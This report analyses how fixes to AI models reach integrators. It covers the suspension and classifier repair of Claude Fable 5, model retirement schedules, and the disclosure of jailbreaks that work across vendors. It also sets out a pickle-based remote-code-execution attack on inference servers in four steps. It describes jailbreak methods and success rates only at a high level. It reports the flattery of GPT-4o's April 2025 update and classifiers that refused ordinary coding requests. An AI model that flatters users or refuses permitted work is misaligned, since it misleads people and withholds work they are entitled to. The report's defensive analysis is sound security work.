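In *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), Classmethod, a Japanese reseller of Anthropic's models, reports that Fable 5 answered a short prompt on Bedrock on the afternoon of 1 July in Japan, when it was still the middle of the night in the eastern United States. Build Fast with AI (2026) puts the return on Anthropic's own services at 3:31pm Eastern that day. Anthropic gives only the date, but if that time is right, the model was available on Bedrock more than twelve hours earlier.

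Bedrock was only partly back at that hour. Classmethod reached the model through a route that spreads requests across US data centres, but the worldwide route and Bedrock's newer Mantle endpoint both returned errors. AWS's launch post had used those two in its sample code, so an integrator that had copied the samples might still have been without the model. One of the errors concerned a data-retention setting, so the tester's configuration may have contributed. Classmethod found the model active in five locations, but not in Stockholm, one of Bedrock's two launch locations for Fable 5.

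The test prompt only asked the model for its name, so the test showed that Fable 5 was answering but not that the new classifier was in place. Amazon later confirmed that Fable 5 was available again on both AWS routes, but did not give a date.

Google's record is less complete. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable 5's launch on 9 June but not its suspension. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026), a feed of the same notes that runs to 15 August, has no entry for the model's return. In a forum post about another Claude model, which reached the platform on 30 June, Google Cloud said Fable 5 would be "returning soon".

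Microsoft made Claude in Foundry generally available on 29 June, while Fable 5 was still switched off (Virtualization Review, *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry*, 2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* says access on all three clouds followed soon after 1 July but gives no exact dates. GitHub's announcement that Fable 5 was back in Copilot, reproduced by traeai (2026), doesn't show when other Foundry customers got access.

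### Suspension, repair and deployment

The legal suspension lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. Its length is a poor measure of how long the repair took, because Anthropic and the Commerce Department were also negotiating. CyberScoop described the outcome as an agreement between them after weeks of talks. On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, roughly 100 according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Mythos 5 lacks Fable 5's safety classifiers, so a better classifier cannot explain why the government allowed its use.

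Anthropic has not said when it started or finished the new classifier. If work began on the day of the order, it took at most 18 days, and probably fewer, since CAISI tested the classifier before the controls ended.

Deployment took about a day or less on Anthropic's own services, on at least part of Bedrock, in GitHub Copilot and on Vercel's gateway. The time is unknown for Google Cloud, Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS. The known times may understate how long the work took, because operators could have installed the classifier during the suspension and waited for permission to switch the model back on. It is also unknown how quickly the same fix would have spread through a live service.

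Fable 5 was withdrawn long before a fix existed, so the patch gap was zero. The model had gone on sale on 9 June, Amazon knew of the flaw by the evening of 11 June, and users lost access by about 10pm the next day. The exposure window was therefore at least one day and less than four. If Anthropic had kept the model running until the new classifier was ready, the window could have stretched to about three weeks.

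However, the order barred foreign nationals and was not designed to close the flaw. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have complied while leaving the unrepaired model open to every US citizen, including any who wanted to misuse it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. With such controls, a future order of this kind might leave the flaw open to some users.

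Withdrawing the model also left other models available. If Anthropic's tests are right, anyone could have used Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 to get the results in Amazon's report throughout those 18 days.

### What integrators lost

GitHub suspended Fable 5 across every version of Copilot on 12 June, from code editors to the phone app, and apologised to its customers. The other Claude models in Copilot kept working. Unless they had early access, integrators had built on Fable 5 for three days at most, so few can have depended on it heavily. The same order against a model in use for a year would have done far more damage. No one appears to have published an estimate of the losses.

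McCann stresses that businesses in Europe and Asia lost the model for 19 days "with no recourse". Chizhik (2026), in *Frontier model offline by official order*, treats the episode as a question of design, because an outage is a much smaller problem for a product that can switch to another model. The switch is easy to configure on Vercel, where customers can list alternative models in order of preference and the gateway tries each in turn if Anthropic refuses a request to Fable 5. But an integrator still has to test its prompts and filters on the second model beforehand, or its product will behave unpredictably after the switch.

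Integrators also had some work to do when the model returned, even though Anthropic had made the fix on the server side. When a classifier blocks a request on Bedrock, the response has the standard HTTP success code and marks the refusal in a separate field. Software that checks only for error codes will treat the refusal as a normal answer. AWS tells customers to handle refusals as a primary response path and warns that Fable 5 refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models.

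AWS's launch post had said that Opus 4.8 would answer harmful prompts instead of Fable 5. Anthropic promised the same automatic switch when Fable 5 returned. But the Bedrock manual describes only a refusal, which leaves the integrator to send the request to another model. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* describes a credit that comes with some of that model's refusals and makes the second request cheaper.

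## Old model versions that stay in service

Anthropic fixed Fable 5 by updating a classifier, and customers kept calling the same model name. An integrator gets a fix to the weights only by switching to a newer model, which it can usually put off until the operator retires the old one. The retirement date therefore limits how long an integrator can go without the fix, and that date varies with the company serving the model.

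Developers don't usually time model retirements to eliminate flaws. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company retires old models to free capacity for new ones. OpenAI's *Deprecations* cited reliability and easier model choice when the company announced the retirement of a batch of older models in April 2026. Both companies describe their newer models as safer, but neither ties a retirement date to a particular fix.

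### Most aliases stop at the next generation

A model name without a date rarely leads to the newest model, although an integrator might expect it to. OpenAI says "gpt-5" and the dated version behind it are both due to stop working on its own service on 11 December 2026. Software that calls "gpt-5" will then get errors instead of answers from GPT-6. Anthropic likewise retired "claude-sonnet-4-5" together with its dated version.

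Google Cloud offers "auto-updated aliases", which always point to the latest stable version of a given Gemini model. In May 2026, every alias on its list pointed to a version in its own model family, so "gemini-2.0-flash" still pointed to a 2.0 model due to be retired a month later, although Gemini 2.5 Flash had been out for almost a year.

Two arrangements move integrators from one model generation to the next: OpenAI's "chat-latest" alias and automatic upgrading on Microsoft Foundry. Foundry customers can choose among three settings for a standard deployment. The deployment can upgrade when Microsoft sets a new default version, upgrade only when its current version expires, or never upgrade, in which case it stops working when that version is retired.

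On 31 March 2026, Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o for standard deployments and moved those deployments to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had not been available for standard deployments until the upgrade introduced it in eight regions. Customers who wanted to test it beforehand had to use a different deployment type.

Customers who reserve capacity get no automatic upgrade and have to migrate by hand. Microsoft makes the replacement available in their regions only about 30 days before the old model retires, compared with about 90 days on its global service. Reserved capacity suits heavy users, so some of the largest deployments may have the least time to test the replacement where they will run it.

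### Notice periods

| Service | Usual notice | If the customer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Requests fail |
| Microsoft Foundry | Date set at launch; reminder at least 60 days before | Standard deployments upgrade unless the customer opted out; reserved capacity stops working |
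| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months for most models, 45 days for some | Requests fail |
| Google Cloud (Gemini) | Date announced once the next stable version is out; no minimum period stated | Requests fail |

The Bedrock row combines two policies. AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers models launched since 7 September 2026, and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers older ones, which all officially get six months.

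Companies don't always keep to these periods. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end the remaining GPT-4o versions on 14 January 2027. It gave 92 days' notice, about half of what it promises for generally available models, and no reason for the difference. AWS's dates for Claude 3 Haiku in Mumbai, Seoul and Singapore leave only 34 days between the start of the wind-down and the end of service.

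Some of the policies allow faster withdrawal in an emergency. OpenAI can shorten its notice for safety or compliance reasons, and Microsoft can do so for a model with security or compliance problems. AWS applies OpenAI's terms, including the safety exception, to GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model it sells on Bedrock. Anthropic's 60-day promise has no such exception, but Anthropic still withdrew Fable 5 within hours of the government's order.

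Notice of a model's retirement may not reach the people who need it. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model on its own API, but it tells cloud customers to check the retirement dates themselves, even on clouds where Anthropic operates the service. Resellers can also set their own notice terms. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, normally emails its customers 14 days before a retirement, though for Anthropic and OpenAI models it may adjust this to the developer's schedule.

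Some integrators have to leave the replacement of old models to their own customers. Make sells a tool that other businesses use to build automated workflows, and those businesses choose the model for each step. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* told them to replace Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 themselves or their workflows would fail. A security fix that comes as a new model therefore reaches a customer's workflows only after the developer trains the model, Make offers it and the customer selects it.

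### GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on each channel

The dates for a single model can be far apart, as they are for GPT-4o. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-5, on 7 August 2025. The table also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, because AWS and Google do not list GPT-4o. Anthropic replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February 2026. The last column gives the longest time an integrator could keep using the old model after its successor's release.

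| Model and channel | Last date | Days after successor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, alias for the ChatGPT version on OpenAI's API | 17 February 2026 | 194 |
| GPT-4o, two older versions, standard deployments on Foundry | 31 March 2026 | 236 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version on Foundry | 1 October 2026 | 420 |
| GPT-4o, dated versions on OpenAI's API | 14 January 2027 | 525 |
| GPT-4o, customers' fine-tuned copies on Foundry | 1 October 2027 | 785 |
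| Sonnet 4.5, Google Cloud (managed by Google) | Not before 29 September 2026; final date not found | At least 224 |
| Sonnet 4.5, Foundry | 19 October or 30 November 2026 | 244 or 286 |
| Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's API | 30 November 2026 | 286 |
| Sonnet 4.5, Bedrock | 8 April 2027 | 415 |

An integrator calling a dated GPT-4o version through OpenAI can stay on it for 525 days after GPT-5's release. One that has fine-tuned GPT-4o on Foundry (trained it further on its own examples) can stay for 785 days. If GPT-5 fixed a weakness in GPT-4o's weights, these are also the longest possible patch gaps. A particular flaw may not have stayed open that long, since the operator may have covered it with a filter.

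Foundry's GPT-4o dates come from the schedule Microsoft published in June 2026, and Microsoft may have changed them since. The same schedule gives 19 October for Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic says its own date, 30 November, applies on Foundry. Google Cloud's *Anthropic's Claude models* gave only an earliest date for the version of Claude that Google manages.

A cloud platform can retire a model earlier or later than its developer does. Foundry's last ordinary GPT-4o version was due to end 105 days before OpenAI's, whereas Bedrock keeps Sonnet 4.5 for 129 days after Anthropic retired it. Bedrock's longest overrun is 494 days, for Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic retired on its own API in July 2025 and AWS scheduled to end in Canada on 27 November 2026.

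These dates also move, and they differ by region. In late October 2025, AWS told customers to stop using Claude 3.7 Sonnet before 28 April 2026, according to its *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*. A later AWS schedule kept the model in Mumbai and London until 13 November. Google offers its Gemini models through two services. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer asked why one service listed 20 October 2026 as that model's retirement date while, according to the other, Google had announced no date.

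Microsoft normally schedules a model's retirement for 18 months after launch. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o got more than 22 months, but under the June schedule GPT-5.5 gets only 12, until 23 April 2027. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI had announced no end date for GPT-5.5 on its own API. If OpenAI gives six months' notice, the model will remain available there longer than on Microsoft's Foundry.

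A model can stay in service after its official retirement date. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown, and AWS allows private arrangements between a customer and the model's developer. Nobody outside those contracts knows how many old models are still running.

Resellers can also retire a model early. *Scheduled for Retirement*, from the German IT company T-Systems, gives 30 November 2026 as the last day for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, although Anthropic has promised to keep both until at least the middle of 2027. T-Systems customers will therefore lose Fable 5 more than six months before Anthropic can retire it.

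AWS also uses price to encourage customers to switch to newer models. In the last months before an older Bedrock model is retired, its developer may charge more for it. For Sonnet 4.5, that period starts on 8 January 2027. Existing customers may also lose access to a model that is being phased out if they haven't used it for 15 days, which could surprise an integrator that keeps an old model only as a backup.

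### Why integrators stay

Changing the model can break a product without producing an error. Developers often ask a model to answer in JSON, a structured format for other software to read. A replacement model can leave out JSON fields, write longer and more hedged summaries, or call tools in a different order while error rates stay flat, according to a summary of Microsoft's migration advice by news.baeke.info (2026). Users tend to notice these changes before monitoring detects them. To find these problems, the integrator has to run its own typical requests through both models and compare the answers.

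Even updates meant to improve a model can change behavior that a product depends on. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant, in ChatGPT and the API, that made answers easier to read and less likely to be long or full of bullet points. Most readers would probably welcome the change, but software that expects a bulleted list might not be able to process the new answers.

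Moving to a newer model sometimes requires changing the request sent to it. *Action Required*, a notice to customers of Kore.ai, which sells software for building AI assistants, gave them two options when Microsoft was about to retire older GPT-4o versions. They could move to a later GPT-4o version without changing their prompts, or move to GPT-5 and rename the setting that limits answer length. Renaming one setting is a small job, but the first option took even less work, so a busy team had an obvious reason to choose it. That team would then have to do the larger migration a few months later, because the first option was good only until 1 October 2026.

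Companies in regulated industries may have to repeat formal checks before upgrading a model. Microsoft advises customers to upgrade low-risk deployments whenever a new default version appears, but to upgrade high-risk or regulated ones manually and only after explicit certification. This is a sensible way to avoid unexpected behaviour, but it means the products where a failure would do the most harm get new weights last.

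Certification may also take longer than the notice period. A company that needs six months to certify a new version will run out of time if it waits for Anthropic's 60-day notice. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device can require a new review by the Food and Drug Administration. The agency can authorise some changes in advance if the manufacturer describes them and explains how it will test them. A manufacturer that builds on someone else's model may struggle to describe the model's next version, particularly on Foundry, where Microsoft names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before the old model retires.

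Customers may also be unable to migrate because the replacement model is not available where their data must be processed. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, the developer of a family wellness app said its data had to be processed in Canada. The recommended Gemini 3 models appeared to be available only through global, US and European locations. The developer wanted to migrate before the deadline but could not find a replacement that met this requirement.

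### How much behaviour changes between versions

The earlier example of GPT-4 getting worse at identifying prime numbers comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). They asked the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5 the same questions. GPT-3.5 got better at identifying prime numbers over the same three months, so an integrator using one model couldn't have predicted the effect on its own product from how the other model changed.

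The researchers also asked for short programs and checked whether the answers would run exactly as returned. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the drop came from formatting marks that the June version added around its code. A person would ignore those marks, but software that runs the answer directly would fail.

The June version of GPT-4 was also harder to attack. When the researchers combined sensitive questions with a well-known jailbreak prompt, GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June. An integrator that stayed on the March version to keep its code working would also have kept the weaker defence. GPT-3.5 barely improved on the same test, so upgrading does not always make a given product meaningfully safer.

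The study covers one developer and two versions from 2023, so the size of these changes is weak evidence about current models. It is still useful because it measured functions and safety on the same versions. OpenAI offered both versions under dated names and kept the March one available for months afterwards, so integrators that had pinned it could avoid the change until OpenAI retired it. Cesarano and Monperrus are therefore not quite right to cite the study as a case in which customers could not select the earlier version.

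### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sometimes a new version introduces a fault. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model excessively flattering. It praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. OpenAI later said that its automated tests and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test specifically for flattery and released the update anyway.

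OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the problem, and the next day started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the faulty version for roughly four days, much less time than any of the Copilot repairs took. OpenAI could act quickly because it already had a working version and didn't need to train a new one.

The update and the rollback were both changes to ChatGPT. The dated GPT-4o versions on OpenAI's API and on Foundry are all from 2024, so integrators that had pinned one never received the update and had nothing to roll back. It is not clear whether "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API alias for the model used in ChatGPT, ever pointed to the faulty version.

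OpenAI withdrew the alias in February 2026 but kept the dated versions in the API, although the title of VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* suggests that GPT-4o would disappear from it altogether. The article quotes a critic who thought GPT-4o's training made it especially prone to flattering users and reinforcing delusions. If he is right, the rollback removed only the worst of the problem, and the integrators that avoided the April update have kept a milder form of it. This is one critic's judgement of the model in general, not of the dated versions.

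### What pinning leaves open to change

Providers differ in how much they explain about what can change around a pinned model's weights.

| Provider | Promises to keep fixed | Says it may change | Leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The weights behind each model ID | Classifiers, request router, sampling logic | Whether "Legacy" models still get new classifiers |
| Microsoft | Weights and API of generally available models | Serving software, for security patches | Content filters |
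| OpenAI | No promise in its deprecation policy | Nothing specified there | Filters and serving software |
| AWS | No promise in its lifecycle policy | "Updates" and "bug fixes" to active models | Whether these include weights or filters |
| Google Cloud | No promise in its Gemini version policy | Which version an alias points to | Filters and serving software behind a stable version |

Anthropic's policy is the most explicit, but it leaves the meaning of "updates" unclear. The company defines a "Legacy" model as one that will no longer receive updates. Since it never changes the weights behind a model ID, "updates" must mean something else, possibly changes to the classifiers. If so, a Legacy model would have only its old defences against new jailbreaks. No model on Anthropic's current list has that status, so the question is theoretical for now.

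Microsoft says that its security patches to the serving software don't change a model's outputs. This is harder to guarantee for a patch to the code that does the model's arithmetic than for a patch to the login system, because a tiny difference in rounding can occasionally change the next word and everything after it. Microsoft's promise excludes preview models, whose weights may change while they are in service.

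HKU SPACE's *Understanding Amazon Bedrock model lifecycle*, the source of AWS's wording, describes active models as receiving maintenance, updates and bug fixes from their developers. Anthropic's promise not to change a Claude model's weights presumably still holds on Bedrock, but an integrator would have to ask whether other developers change theirs. The description mentions no maintenance for models being wound down, so it's unclear whether Sonnet 4.5 will get any new safeguards during its last six months on Bedrock.

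The way an integrator calls a model can also change. Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 removed "temperature", a setting that controls how much a model varies its answers, and two related settings. Requests to that version fail if they include any of the three, whichever model they are for. An integrator can avoid this by staying on an earlier API version, but then has two version numbers to track.

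Pinning a model version leaves its filters open to change, so providers can still improve security by strengthening the filters on old models. But a new filter can make a pinned product refuse requests it used to answer, as happened with coding requests after Anthropic updated Fable 5's classifier. To notice such changes, integrators have to repeat their tests on a schedule, even when the model name in their code has not changed.

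## Jailbreaks that affect several developers at once

Some jailbreaks work on models from many companies. Each company has to make its own fix, because a developer's filter update protects only the people who use that developer's models. In spring 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988, tried to organise a response to two such jailbreaks.

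### Seven companies and one reply

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (25 April 2025) describes one technique that hides a harmful request inside fiction and another that exploits a question about how a model should refuse. The first worked, with almost the same wording, on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. The second worked on all of these except Meta AI. CERT/CC considered both low severity on their own, but warned that attackers could use them to obtain phishing emails or malware.

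CERT/CC had contacted seven companies before it published.

| Company | Notified | Days before publication | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 | None |

Microsoft has no entry, although CERT/CC listed Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks.

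DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the model's architecture, and that it would keep improving its protections. It did not claim that its model resisted the technique. CERT/CC still recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, even though the text of the same advisory names it among the affected services. The machine-readable copy repeats the "not affected" status and gives no status for any other company, so a security team that imports such records automatically would conclude that only DeepSeek was safe.

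The fixes are just as poorly documented. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services, but it printed only DeepSeek's statement and did not say which vendors had changed what, or when. Some developers may have blocked both techniques within days, but without dates, nobody can calculate how long any of the eight services was exposed. The advisory also lists companies but not model versions, so an integrator that had pinned a version could not look up whether that version was affected.

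OpenAI had been more forthcoming about a jailbreak that affected only its own product. CERT/CC published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) in January, after one of the same researchers reported the problem. Cullen, who wrote both advisories, quoted OpenAI thanking the researcher and promising to keep making its models more robust.

### Why one fix doesn't serve everyone

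When several products share a faulty software library, the library's maintainers can write one patch for all of them. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models cannot be fixed this way, because the companies trained their models separately and there is no common code to patch. The jailbreak works on all of them because each model is trained both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and the jailbreak exploits the conflict between the two.

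Each developer therefore has to retrain its own model or classifier, and doing so doesn't protect other developers' models. Even a product that uses the developer's own model may remain exposed. If the product switches to another developer's model after a refusal, as Vercel's gateway allows, it may send the attack to a model that is still vulnerable.

Developers also have no agreed test for whether a jailbreak is fixed. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, notes that they have no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models and deployments. One developer might call a jailbreak fixed after blocking the reported prompt, while another might first try hundreds of rewordings.

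Whether a jailbreak works can also depend on an integrator's settings. Cisco's *Proprietary problems* found that attacks spread over several messages had a success rate about 45 percentage points lower against Grok 4.1 Fast when its reasoning mode was on. So a fix that holds in one product could fail in another built on the same model. Integrators also can't assume that the product around the model will stop attacks that the model doesn't. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested consumer products because it expected them to add strong protections of their own, but it could jailbreak all the ones it tested in some way.

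It is hard to choose a publication date when developers finish their fixes at different times. If a coordinator publishes before the slowest developer has finished, attackers learn that the method works on that developer's model. If the coordinator delays publication, the other developers' customers have to wait longer for the information.

### Old techniques on new models

Publicly known techniques still defeat some recent models, although developers have blocked many of the exact prompts in circulation. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI security nonprofit FAR.AI, reports tests of 1,500 attacks that combined 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. A computer chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester picked the other 500. The researchers called an attack universal if it obtained usable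 harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

These are the results from mid-July 2026. The costs are FAR.AI's estimates for an attacker who searches at random with FAR.AI's own tools.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
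| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks worked on Grok 4.5, and none worked on the two strongest models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, argues that every weakness it found belongs to a class of attack that other developers already defend against. If so, the developers of Grok and Gemini could close much of the gap without new research. However, a developer can improve in one area and not in others. Grok 4.5 had none of the 10 universal biology jailbreaks that the expert had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in the other four areas.

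A zero in the table means only that a model resisted these particular attacks. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack based on the model's responses, which can be much stronger. They found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, but CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found one in six hours in April. OpenAI may have improved the safeguards between the two tests.

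Developers' rankings can also change within months. F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) ranked Grok 4.5 last on the security company's index in August, but a later edition, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 third. On Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which uses different attacks, a single attempt has a 5.7% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November. That gap between developers is far smaller than the one FAR.AI found in July.

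### Where a researcher can report one

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that a person who finds a shared jailbreak has to approach each developer separately, and that several developers have no suitable place to send it. Barton-Cooper has found jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI and co-authored its leaderboard.

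OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to be accepted to the programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. The agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or have no such programme. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

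Developers do listen to better-connected researchers. FAR.AI tests models for OpenAI and other developers before release, and it sent companies an unredacted copy of its leaderboard report before publishing it. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in their essay that developers "contest severity, set safeguard update timelines unilaterally" and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding. They also say that developers grade reports by mostly private criteria and have a reason to grade them low, because a serious jailbreak is embarrassing. This is only the researchers' account, and the essay gives no repair times to show how slow developers are.

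No developer appears to have answered the essay publicly. Google had already said that a disclosure programme isn't the right solution because fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those and found no way to describe a method or track a report. They also argue that repairs needn't be slow, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Anthropic repaired Fable 5 within 18 days, which supports their argument for a single narrow technique. Hundreds of combinations worked on Gemini, which suggests that Google has a larger job. But a company can still accept a report and tell the researcher what it plans to do, even if the repair will be slow.

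Anthropic now has a more open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Anyone can report a jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other developers. The channel doesn't pay for reports or cover biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to run a similar channel all year round, publish its grading criteria and narrow its confidentiality agreements.

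In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive each report, grade it, and notify all the affected developers and the relevant governments at once. The proposal does not list integrators among those to notify. Everyone would keep the jailbreak confidential for a limited period while the developers worked on repairs. Afterwards, the researcher could publish, and the clearinghouse would release figures on how long each model took to fix, which would supply the dates missing from the 2025 advisory.

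Barton-Cooper and Gleave model the clearinghouse on CERT/CC. That makes the 2025 case an awkward precedent, because an independent coordinator notified seven companies and six gave no statement. A clearinghouse would need some way to make developers respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave concede that FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026 to send reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, depends on developers choosing to engage.

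### What developers tell one another

Some developers already have a private channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit. The Forum's *Publications* dates its first information-sharing agreement to 28 March 2025, about three weeks after CERT/CC sent its first notices. In June 2026, the Forum told a congressional subcommittee that its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

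The Forum's members run five of the eight services in the CERT/CC advisory. The companies behind DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral are not members, so a warning shared only within the Forum would have missed Grok's developer, whose model was the weakest in FAR.AI's tests. Amazon and Microsoft, which run large cloud platforms, are members, but most integrators are not. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the information-sharing channel. Until it does, outsiders can't tell how quickly word of a typical jailbreak reaches the other members, or whether it reaches them at all.

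### Two scales for severity

Developers and governments also lack a common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partner companies. In November the Forum followed with version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. It is taking comments until 21 December, according to Kumari, in *Explained*. Both scales cover only cybersecurity, and both ask nearly the same four questions:

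- How much does the jailbreak add to what attackers can already do?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skill does it take to use?
- How easily can an attacker find it?

The Forum scores each of the four components from 0 to 3. Anthropic adds up the scores to reach a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the first component also limits how far the others can move the final rating. If the jailbreak adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools, scoring stops at CJS-0. Reviewers can raise the result, for example if no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it.

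Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on models from four developers. It gives an attacker almost everything the models could do without safeguards, helps with both finding vulnerabilities and writing malware, and needs no skill to use. Finding it took a lot of computing power. A month later, someone posts it online. On the Forum's scale, it would score roughly as follows.

| Component | While confidential | After the post |
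|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 |
| Total out of 12 | 9 | 12 |

On Anthropic's scale, the post would likewise raise the discoverability score from zero to the maximum, which is sensible because anyone can now use the technique. But none of the components depends on how many developers are affected, so the total would be the same if the technique worked on one company's model instead of four. On 0DIN's rival scale, *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a jailbreak that affects four of five vendors scores 1.5 points higher out of 10 than one that affects a single vendor, all else being equal.

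A score can also fall without any repair, because both scales score a jailbreak relative to whatever else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The lower score is a fair measure of risk, but an integrator can't infer from a drop to CJS-0 that the model's developer has fixed anything.

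A developer could argue that a jailbreak of its model adds little because the same technique works on a competitor's. Anthropic's draft doesn't settle whether competitors' jailbroken models count as tools that attackers already have. If they do, each developer's failure to repair its model would lower the score for all the others.

Anthropic's draft sets no repair deadline at any level and doesn't require developers to tell integrators. Tom's Hardware and Kumari describe the Forum's framework as a way to rank jailbreaks and decide which to fix first, and neither mentions a deadline or a duty to tell integrators. An integrator could write its own deadline into a contract, such as 14 days for anything critical. Tying that deadline to the Forum's scores would be premature, since the Forum advises against relying on them while it collects comments.

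## ShadowMQ: one flaw copied into many inference servers

A patch to a shared library protects the products that load it, but not those whose programmers copied the code into their own projects. Oligo Security, which sells tools for monitoring software as it runs, found nearly the same error in six inference servers. It named the pattern ShadowMQ and published its findings in November 2025. By then, four of the projects had fixed the flaw or disabled the affected code, but Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve had no fix and SGLang had an incomplete one. Researchers were still finding new flaws of the same kind in SGLang in July 2026.

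### How a message becomes a program

A large model often doesn't fit on one graphics processor, so the inference server splits the work between several processes, sometimes on several machines. These processes constantly send each other data. The six servers sent these messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and packed them with pickle, a data format built into Python.

Pickle can turn almost any Python object into a string of bytes and rebuild it at the other end. As CERT/CC explains, a pickle contains instructions for rebuilding the object as well as the object's data, and Python carries out those instructions while it unpacks the message. The instructions can make Python run any code the sender likes. An attack takes four steps:

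1. The server opens a ZeroMQ connection for messages from its other processes, without asking for a password or key.
2. The attacker finds a way to send messages to that connection. If the server listens on all its network addresses and no firewall blocks the way, this can be done from the internet.
3. The attacker sends a pickle whose instructions tell Python to run a command.
4. The server unpacks the message, and the command runs with the server's own permissions.

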